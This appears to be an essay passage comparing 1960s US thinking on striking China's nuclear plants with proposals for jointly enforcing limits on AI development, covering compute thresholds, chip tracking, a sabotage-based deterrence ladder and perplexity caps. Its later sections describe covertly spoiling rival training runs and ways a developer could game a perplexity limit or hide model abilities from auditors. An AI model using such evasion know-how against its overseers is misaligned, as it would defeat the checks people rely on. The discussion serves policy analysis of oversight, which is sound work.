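In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the known attacks on nuclear facilities from 1941 to 2000 and the cases where a government seriously considered one. They counted a case as serious if a leader or cabinet-level official authorized force, asked another country to cooperate in an attack, or argued privately for one. Kennedy's instructions to Harriman come close to meeting the second test. Fuhrmann and Kreps then looked for the features of the two countries involved that best predicted force.

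A history of violent conflict between the two countries was strongly associated with force, with a coefficient of 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same result, which confirms the arithmetic but adds no new cases. Governments were also much more likely to consider attacking authoritarian countries than democracies.

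Past fighting explains the change in Soviet behavior well, since the border battles with China came between Khrushchev's refusal and Davydov's question. It explains American behavior less well. By 1963 the United States had fought China in Korea and regarded its government as fanatical, yet Kennedy did not order a strike. Fuhrmann and Kreps treat past fighting as typically necessary for an attack, so it can explain why Americans considered a raid but not why they held back.

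The main objection to the finding is that attacks on nuclear plants are rare and mostly happen during wars that started for other reasons. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) identified only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Iraq bombed an Iranian nuclear power plant repeatedly in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. Cases like that strengthen the statistical link between past fighting and attacks on nuclear plants, but they are weak evidence about the role of fear of the bomb.

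*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), a separate study, examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. The peacetime raids delayed the target's program only modestly. The wartime raids did less, because the attackers missed or did not know where the important plants were. The successful attackers struck well before a bomb was imminent, when an attack is hardest to defend under international law. American planners faced this problem in 1963, because the best time to bomb Lanzhou was before anyone could have shown that a Chinese bomb was close.

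A raid might not have achieved even a modest delay. Research published by Harvard's Belfer Center found that the raid on Osiraq provoked "a far more focused and determined" Iraqi effort, which had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. China, which had continued alone after the Soviets withdrew, might have reacted the same way, so a possible partner had reason to doubt how long a raid would delay its bomb.

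### Power shifts

Governments may also strike because they expect a rival to grow much stronger. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Nuno Monteiro summarizes a formal model of this problem that he built with Alexandre Debs. They distinguish shifts in power that come from economic growth from those that come from a decision to arm. If rivals can see a country arming, it has to expect a preventive war, and that threat alone deters it and keeps the peace. The danger comes from secrecy, because a country that thinks it can arm unnoticed may try to present its rivals with a finished weapon, and rivals who know this may attack on incomplete evidence.

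China does not fit the model neatly. The Americans knew by 1960 that it had a nuclear program, and Mao knew that they could bomb it, but he went ahead and they did not attack. The model can still explain this if the American threat was too weak to deter him, because a war with China would have harmed the United States more than a few Chinese bombs could. Robert Johnson judged that it would, and Mao seems to have gambled on something similar.

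The model fits this case less well on the effect of uncertainty. In the model, uncertainty makes attacks more likely because the stronger side fears what it cannot see. In 1963, American uncertainty about where China's weapons plants were also made an attack less attractive, because a raid might have missed the plant that mattered.

The strategic theory of preventive war holds that a declining power attacks if it expects a large shift in power against it and has a plan for winning quickly. Andreas Jarblad argued in 2007 that the theory cannot explain why the United States decided to leave China alone. The best answer is that neither condition held. American intelligence expected China's arsenal to stay small for many years, and no one in Washington had a plan for winning a war with China quickly.

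This answer is persuasive about the military plan but less so about the forecast. Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the decade, while Robert Johnson expected it to change little. Whether Washington foresaw a large shift in power depends on whose forecast we use, and the two presidents' forecasts mattered most.

### What leaders believed

According to Georgia Tech, political scientist Rachel Whitlark argues in a book comparing five American presidents and several Israeli prime ministers that a leader's own beliefs drive policy toward other countries' nuclear programs. A 2018 Carnegie Endowment commentary on an earlier Whitlark article summarizes the Chinese case. Kennedy was deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons and considered a range of military options. Lyndon Johnson was more optimistic about managing nuclear-armed adversaries, and those options were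 dropped just before China's first test.

The plants, Rusk, McNamara and both Bundys were the same under Kennedy and Johnson, which makes the comparison appealing. But by September 1964 Moscow had already refused once, an election was near, and a raid would have gained less than in 1963. Johnson had not ruled out joint action either. The same review, as published by ISSF, a scholarly forum, found "a few historical anomalies" in the account of Johnson. Kennedy's beliefs probably explain why he pursued the question so hard, but they cannot show that he would have ordered a strike, because he never had to choose.

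Leaders' beliefs are even harder to use in explaining the partner's choice, because nobody knows whether Khrushchev was as calm about a Chinese bomb as he told Harriman. If he was, Whitlark's approach explains his refusal. But he may have been pretending, in which case his reasons lay in his quarrel with Mao and what he said about the bomb was an excuse.

### A simple model of the partner's choice

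Simple arithmetic can bring these considerations together. Suppose that a partner agrees to joint force only if

p × T × v − c + s > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, T is the number of years it delays the target, v is the value to the partner of each year of delay, c is the partner's loss from taking part, and s is any side payment. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and their units have no meaning outside the example. Only T = 4 has some basis in the record, since it is the low end of Robert Johnson's estimate of the delay from a successful attack on China.

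If p = 0.5, T = 4, v = 2 and c = 10, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 4 × 2 = 4. This is 6 less than the cost, so the side payment has to exceed 6.

| Illustration | p | T | v | c | Benefit minus cost | Side payment must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, 1963 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 10 | −6 | 6 |
| Moscow, 1963, if success were certain | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | −2 | 2 |
| Washington, 1969, indifferent to delay | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
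| Washington, 1969, harmed by delay | 0.5 | 4 | −1 | 10 | −12 | 12 |
| The same, if success were certain | 1 | 4 | −1 | 10 | −14 | 14 |

For Moscow in 1963, v was positive but small, because Khrushchev thought a Chinese bomb was years away, and c was high, because of his contest with Mao. With these values, even a raid that was certain to work would not have been worth joining unless Moscow got something in return. Better bombers or photographs would have reduced what Moscow needed in return, but not to zero. If p stayed at 0.5, the raid would have had to delay China's bomb by more than ten years to be worth joining on its own, and no American planner promised a delay close to that long.

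Giving up the Multilateral Force was the obvious concession for Washington to offer. It was worth less than Barber supposed, because Moscow could hope to see the planned fleet abandoned without helping against China, as happened in 1966.

For Washington in 1969, unlike for Khrushchev, each year of Chinese weakness had zero or negative value (v), because Nixon and Kissinger wanted China as a counterweight. When v is negative, a more effective strike makes the deal worse, and the required payment in the table rises from 12 to 14. Washington's costs were probably lower than Khrushchev's had been, because it had no alliance with Beijing. But Davydov offered nothing in return, and without a side payment, any positive cost was enough reason for Washington to refuse.

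Kennedy and Davydov were also both interested in the other side's acquiescence to an attack, which should be less burdensome than flying bombers. That lowers c, but not to zero, because the Chinese would have wanted to know why the other power had stood aside, and the attacker would have known the reason.

The model leaves out several things that affected the real decisions. One is the risk of a leak, which Khrushchev had reason to fear, and Helms was the source of one in 1969. If an approach becomes public, even a partner who refused may have to explain why a rival thought it worth asking them.

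Mistrust reduces the value of concessions offered for a rival's help. A promise to drop a NATO fleet next year is worth less than dropping it today, and the rival cannot take back its help after a raid. The rival may also suspect a trap, as Kissinger did in 1969. Soviet leaders had reason to wonder whether Kennedy wanted to stop the Chinese bomb or to finish off the Sino-Soviet alliance.

The two governments also knew different things about the Chinese plants, so they would not have used the same numbers. Agreeing on p and T would have required sharing intelligence before either side had committed to anything. A single figure for c also hides the small chance of a very large loss, which worried the Joint Chiefs most. In 1969 the Soviet leaders may have been divided, in which case no single set of numbers would describe their views.

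### Why the controls were easier

In 2015, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained the controls as superpower "collusion." Earlier scholars had described the Nonproliferation Treaty either as a cartel that the two superpowers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain that countries without the bomb accepted because it suited them. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model in which both descriptions are partly right. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduces several reviews of their article.

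In Coe and Vaynman's model, most countries prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will voluntarily forgo the bomb if their neighbors do. A few want it regardless, and somebody has to stop them. Doing so alone is difficult and risky for a superpower. If Washington threatens to abandon a client over its bomb program, Moscow can offer the client protection or technology and gain a friend. Each superpower therefore needs to know that the other will not take advantage. If both hold back, each can press its own clients, and the burden is bearable because there are so few holdouts. Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" because the two governments reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and made certain other countries bear the burden.

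In the 1950s neither superpower wanted such an arrangement. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Watson Institute, 2019) describes Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller's research on how both gave up secrecy in that decade and began sharing nuclear technology with allies, including France and China. Coe and Vaynman think that the trouble France and China then caused inside their alliances persuaded the superpowers to stop.

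Much of the later record fits this account, including American pressure on West Germany and the Soviet warning about South Africa's test site. Coe and Vaynman also collected data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply with the treaty, and report that it supports their predictions.

Their account also helps explain why the two powers could not treat China in 1963 as they later treated West Germany. Collusion is easier when each side can discipline its own client by threatening to withdraw something it provides. Moscow had already ended its aid to China, so only force was left, and using force against an ally would have hurt Moscow far more than giving a private warning. The earlier arithmetic can also be applied to the controls, again with invented numbers. If p = 0.5, v = 2, the effect lasts ten years instead of four, and the cost falls to 4, the benefit is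 10 and the result is +6, so the partner needs no side payment.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux's forum, doubts one part of this explanation, that quarrels with France and China caused the change. In Nuti's view, the Soviet Union was becoming able to destroy the United States, so both governments needed to make Europe stable, above all by preventing a West German bomb. Nuti cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who quotes a Soviet diplomat as saying that the treaty "is directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticize India's test in 1974, by which time West Germany had signed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) likewise attributes Lyndon Johnson's interest in the treaty to a wider ambition to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

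Nuti's account of the treaty's origins is more convincing, since Soviet officials in 1963 stressed the West German danger and played down the Chinese one. Coe and Vaynman's account better explains the period after about 1970. By 1977 West Germany had ratified the treaty and the United States and the Soviet Union had reached rough parity in arms, yet they still worked together on South Africa, which threatened neither of them.

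A third reason for the change in American policy, according to Miller (2015), is that officials became much more afraid after 1964 that one new nuclear power would lead to others. Washington favored nuclear-sharing arrangements with allies while that fear was weak and turned to the treaty when it grew. The Gilpatric committee's predictions about India, Japan and Pakistan fit this argument well. However, Miller's argument concerns American officials and does not explain why Moscow agreed.

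None of these explanations makes nonproliferation either government's first priority. Szalontai's research also suggests that after the invasion of Afghanistan, Moscow was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants. Pakistan was supplying the Afghan resistance and India was a Soviet friend, so Moscow would benefit from a year's delay in Pakistan's nuclear program and had little to lose by tolerating the attack. If Szalontai is right, a superpower could accept preventive force when its own client used it against its rival's client.

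### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists. On 22 June the United States joined in, dropping fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and firing cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire took hold two days later. The two allies acted together, and neither is known to have asked Moscow or Beijing to take part.

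In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear program was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. In April and October 2024, the two countries fired on each other's territory. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had spread its program over several sites, might have hidden others, and had the engineers to rebuild.

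Officials disagreed about how long the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear program. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer say where that uranium was. Even the Pentagon's figure is well below the four to five years that Robert Johnson had expected from a successful attack on China, and the attackers now knew much less about the program than before.

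The delay did not satisfy the United States and Israel for long. On 28 February 2026 they attacked Iran again, this time in a much wider war that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on its first day. They gave Iran's nuclear program as one of their reasons.

Russia and China condemned both attacks but did not fight for Iran. Vladimir Putin called the 2025 strikes unprovoked aggression, and Russia, China and Pakistan proposed a Security Council resolution calling for a ceasefire. Russia had signed a partnership treaty with Iran in January 2025, but the treaty did not oblige it to defend Iran, and Russia was already at war in Ukraine. China was the main buyer of Iranian oil. In 1964 Robert Johnson had predicted a similar response from Moscow to a US strike on China, with loud protest but no retaliation. Lyndon Johnson would not strike without Soviet cooperation, however, and Donald Trump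 attacked Iran without waiting for Russia to cooperate.

Rivals once shared controls on Iran too. Russia and China voted for UN sanctions against it between 2006 and 2010, and joined the United States and three European governments in the 2015 agreement that limited its enrichment. Trump took the United States out of that agreement in 2018. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Russia and China voted against the resolution. When Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions in September 2025, Russia and China refused to recognize them. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that competition among the great powers is weakening the cooperation on which nonproliferation has depended.

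## What joint enforcement against an AI project would require

American planners in 1963 looked for the plants that would make China's uranium and plutonium, because a bomb needs one or the other. AI has no equivalent material, but developers need large amounts of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most proposals for holding other states and companies to a limit on AI start with compute, because it comes from chips, which inspectors can count.

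### Compute, chips, data centers and weights

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental work.

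The chips that do this arithmetic are specialized and expensive. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a leading model takes thousands of them. Developers keep them in data centers, which supply the electricity, cooling and fast connections that let the chips work on one model together.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, developers have it attempt tasks and reward the results they want, which teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Both stages adjust the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights fit on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to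 train.

### The four steps

Joint enforcement would need a rule, a way to detect a breach, a demand that the violator stop, and measures to take if the demand failed. Kennedy's officials spent most of their effort on the last step. China had accepted no rule against building a bomb, and American detection was poor. Bundy spoke of declaring the Chinese program unacceptable, but Washington is not known to have told Beijing to stop or face an attack. The pressure on South Africa in 1977 followed more of these steps, from a reported test site to a demand for assurances.

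The MIRI draft shows what the steps might look like for AI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To detect breaches, governments would trace chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, informers and surprise inspections, then station inspectors where the chips are. Against a breach, they would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions, then other means of disrupting the project.

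Developers are likely to resist inspection more than any other step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading American developers. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. It made these redactions even though it had agreed to let METR in and METR is not a competitor. A developer would have much more to fear from inspectors sent by a rival government.

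### How AI projects differ from China's plants

| | China's bomb program, 1963 | A large AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A few big plants, which analysts photographed and misread | Big data centers are easy to see; what the chips are doing is not |
| Suppliers | The Soviet Union, which had already left | A few companies make the chips and the machines behind them |
| Delay from a strike | Four to five years, by Robert Johnson's estimate | Perhaps a year or so for one data center |
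| Copying | Nobody can copy uranium | Anyone with access can copy the weights |

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that satellites would easily spot a government superintelligence project in the American desert. Satellites probably would find the building, but a photograph of a data center reveals less than a photograph of Lanzhou did, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Analysts mistook a fuel plant for a reactor in 1963, and they would do no better at telling these two uses apart from the air. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to find out what satellites can't, and think an undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most companies' projects.

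Control over suppliers would be the clearest advantage in enforcing an AI limit compared with stopping China's bomb in 1963. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and a single company in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. Moscow lost its hold over China when it withdrew its specialists in 1960, whereas AI developers need new chips every year or two to keep up. A cutoff would still come too late for a project that already had its chips, much as the Soviet withdrawal came too late to stop Lanzhou. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find existing chips as well as track new ones, since the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

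No good record shows how long a strike on a data center would delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues write that building one underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and adds several years, which implies that an ordinary one takes about a year. An owner who had kept copies of the weights and could buy new chips might lose little more than a year. With the invented values for Moscow in the previous section's model, cutting the delay from four years to one raises the side payment a partner would need from more than 6 to more than 9.

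Striking the chip factories would cause a much longer delay than striking data centers would. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build AI infrastructure if governments had dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them. In this respect, a chip factory resembles the uranium plant at Lanzhou more than a data center does. But the attacking countries' own companies buy chips from the same factories.

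Copying an AI model has only a weak nuclear parallel. Pakistan needed years to turn stolen centrifuge designs into enriched uranium, whereas a thief who took model weights would have a working model. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model, because a later rule would have to cover running models as well as training them, and would need much more intrusive controls.

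### Falling compute

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. Suppose a project needs 100,000 chips now and the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. After *t* years, the same project would need 100,000 ÷ 3ᵗ chips. The costs below assume the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000.

| Years from now | Chips needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
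| 0 | 100,000 | $3.1 billion |
| 1 | 33,000 | $1 billion |
| 2 | 11,000 | $350 million |
| 3 | 3,700 | $120 million |
| 4 | 1,200 | $39 million |

Only a few governments and companies could pay for the first row, but thousands could pay for the last. Enforcers who began with a handful of third parties to watch could have thousands within four years. The number of possible bomb makers has not grown like this, because a bomb still takes kilograms of uranium or plutonium.

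The threefold figure is a historical average that Scher and colleagues take from research published in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses data on training compute to estimate how much of the growth in models' abilities came from more compute and how much from better software. The estimate depends on compute figures that outsiders often have to guess. According to a Chinese technology news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. If they do, they attribute too little of the growth to software, and the true fall in required compute may be faster than threefold.

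In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how well 13 of its models predicted text after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the models' prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Larger training runs may explain part of the gain, so the compute needed for a given ability is not necessarily falling seven times as fast. A METR staff member, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought that much of the recent acceleration in AI research came from using compute more efficiently. This evidence also suggests that, for 2026, an estimate of a threefold annual fall in the compute needed is more likely too low than too high. If the fall were tenfold a year,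 a figure used only for illustration, the project in the table would need 1,000 chips after two years and ten after four.

A fixed limit on compute therefore weakens every year. At the threefold rate, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-R1 by the spring of 2026 with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI's rule would allow. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less, so even a limit at that higher level would not have covered them.

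The enforcing powers would also undermine their own limit, because their laboratories make many of the discoveries that reduce the compute a third party needs, and those discoveries leak or are published. They could keep lowering the compute threshold, which would mean monitoring more and more people, or they could restrict the research itself.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks runs an AI safety nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded a company that supplies data for training AI. Their proposal does not include a signed agreement. They argue that each superpower will sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain a decisive lead or lose control of a dangerous system. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists.

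Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures. Espionage comes first, followed by covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker spoils a training run so that the model turns out badly. Next come open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities. They permit force but think that physical attacks are "likely unnecessary." They want both sides to state the steps of the ladder in advance, build data centers away from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. The threat of sabotage would also let each side demand inspections of the other. Governments might eventually use AI systems as inspectors that report only whether a site is complying, although Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative.

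In the paper's scheme, each superpower enforces against the other on its own judgment. The paper deals with terrorists and small hostile states separately, under nonproliferation, and argues that the powers share an interest in tracking chips, stopping smugglers and protecting model weights. These controls resemble the supplier controls of the 1970s. The closest the paper comes to joint action is a mention of "joint off-switches."

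American thinking about crippling China's nuclear program has been cited as a precedent for preventive action. It is a precedent only for considering such action, because neither Kennedy nor Lyndon Johnson ordered a strike.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to an AI race but identifies serious problems with it. Sabotage would probably slow AI progress without permanently stopping it, and could lead to a military conflict. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would remain as a threat, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose developing better cyberattacks and discouraging hardened sites, which partly answers this problem. But a government that feared sabotage would have good reason to harden its sites anyway. The strikes on Iran are also a warning,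 because inspectors could not say afterwards where the enriched uranium was.

### An agreement led by two governments

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition as the first members of its executive council, and the draft's thresholds would bind them too. The Nonproliferation Treaty, by contrast, let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. Scher and colleagues think both countries have to take part. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused without making others comply, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

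The coalition would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. This low limit roughly matches the other thresholds. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that developers now often use for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 80 days. Scher and colleagues conclude that the agreement must also restrict research that makes AI more capable or undermines inspection. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, and officials could interview them and protect informers.

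The coalition would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines to states outside the agreement. If that failed, it would impose sanctions, and members could then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. The main text neither names force nor rules it out, and it compares these steps with past interventions against violators of arms control agreements.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities it would stop, and because each side would suspect the other of cheating. Without the threat of force, they write, governments would break the treaty. The MIRI draft tries to answer this objection with inspectors and a coalition willing to act, so both proposals rely on the threat of force. They differ over whether governments should agree on a rule before they start sabotaging one another's AI projects.

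Critics worry that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They concede that a country could break the agreement and quickly train a dangerous model, because the draft leaves existing chips in use. They rely on inspection and political will instead of destroying the chips, which they judged would lose too much support. They admit that this political will does not exist yet and propose starting with smaller steps to build trust.

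*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Aguirre (2025), also calls for an agreement led by the United States and China, with an agency like the IAEA and chips that report how their owners use them. In its worked example, the US government would first ask every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop new training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Because this relies on American law and American chips rather than force, it would reach many companies abroad, but a third party with no customers or suppliers in the United States could ignore it. If a developer used a larger model's output to train a smaller one, the larger model's compute would count too, which would close an obvious loophole. Aguirre would lower the limit as software improved, and by McCandlish's account it would need lowering a good deal.

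### Proposals from 2026

Much of the newer work is about companies that might agree to slow down, rather than states that refuse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company that spends 64 percent of its compute on making its models more capable and 19 percent on serving customers would shift most of that first share to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They think that is probably too short to prevent a disaster and would use the year to prepare something more lasting, such as the MIRI agreement.

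A cap on capabilities work depends on deciding which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that holds up when companies relabel their work to escape it. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would leave the company no reason to spend compute on safety. Their own definition is more complicated and tends to count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They accept that no definition can identify exactly which work makes AI more capable.

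OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have proposed an international organization that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow them when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

| Proposal | Who enforces | Against whom | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Each superpower separately | Mainly the rival superpower | Allowed, as a late step |
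| Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | Members that cheat and states outside | Not excluded |
| Aguirre | The US government at first, later an agency | Companies at first | None in the opening step |
| Larsen and Dean | Auditors | AI companies | None |

### The dispute over perplexity

If compute is a poor measure of ability, a rule could try to measure ability more directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) suggests a way, arguing that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A lower score is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, which is about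 1.39 for a perplexity of 4.

Pachocki expects powerful new abilities to emerge at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of roughly 2. He proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their closest approximation of "model IQ."

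The first difficulty is that companies cut text into different pieces. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more pieces per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in four. One company treats the word as a single piece, so its model scores 4. The other splits it in two, and its model gives each half a probability of one in two, so it scores 2. The models predict equally well, but the second has crossed a limit of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale and the first is far from it. Scoring each model per character, on the same documents, would remove this distortion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a common set of test documents.

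Cheating is harder to prevent, because a company under such a limit would want a bad score. Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler trick, and some innocent changes in training method could also raise perplexity. They would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the company had hidden.

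Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but wrote that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, and he argued that limiting it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives evidence for Kaplan's concern. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

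They also worry that companies' researchers would keep finding better methods while waiting to use them. A company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. They still favor the proposal because it would gain time and set a standard that others could improve, but they would add limits on the research.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in this respect, since nobody disputes how to weigh uranium. Perplexity is also harder to check from outside than compute. A government can estimate a rival's chips from sales records and electricity use, but it can measure perplexity only by running the model, and a third party that refuses inspection will not hand its model over. The rule is unfinished even for willing companies. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen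 to a company that broke it.

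## Could Washington and Beijing enforce AI limits on others?

Any plan for joint enforcement, such as the MIRI draft, assumes that the United States and China could agree on a limit. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not agreed on a limit for themselves, and neither has published anything about a limit for others.

### What the two governments have agreed

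A few days after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, had agreed to government talks on AI. Guo called the countries "two leading AI powers," according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The two countries signed nothing on AI in May, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

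US and Chinese officials first discussed AI formally in September, during trade talks in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" at the meeting for AI incidents that could affect national security.

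The main written commitments came on 25 and 26 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both, which are nearly identical. The governments would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet again in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House wrote "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government wrote "AI."

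Neither government has explained which incidents would warrant an alert. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The joint result it reports, however, was a decision to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. A longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Neither account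 mentions a session of the AI dialogue.

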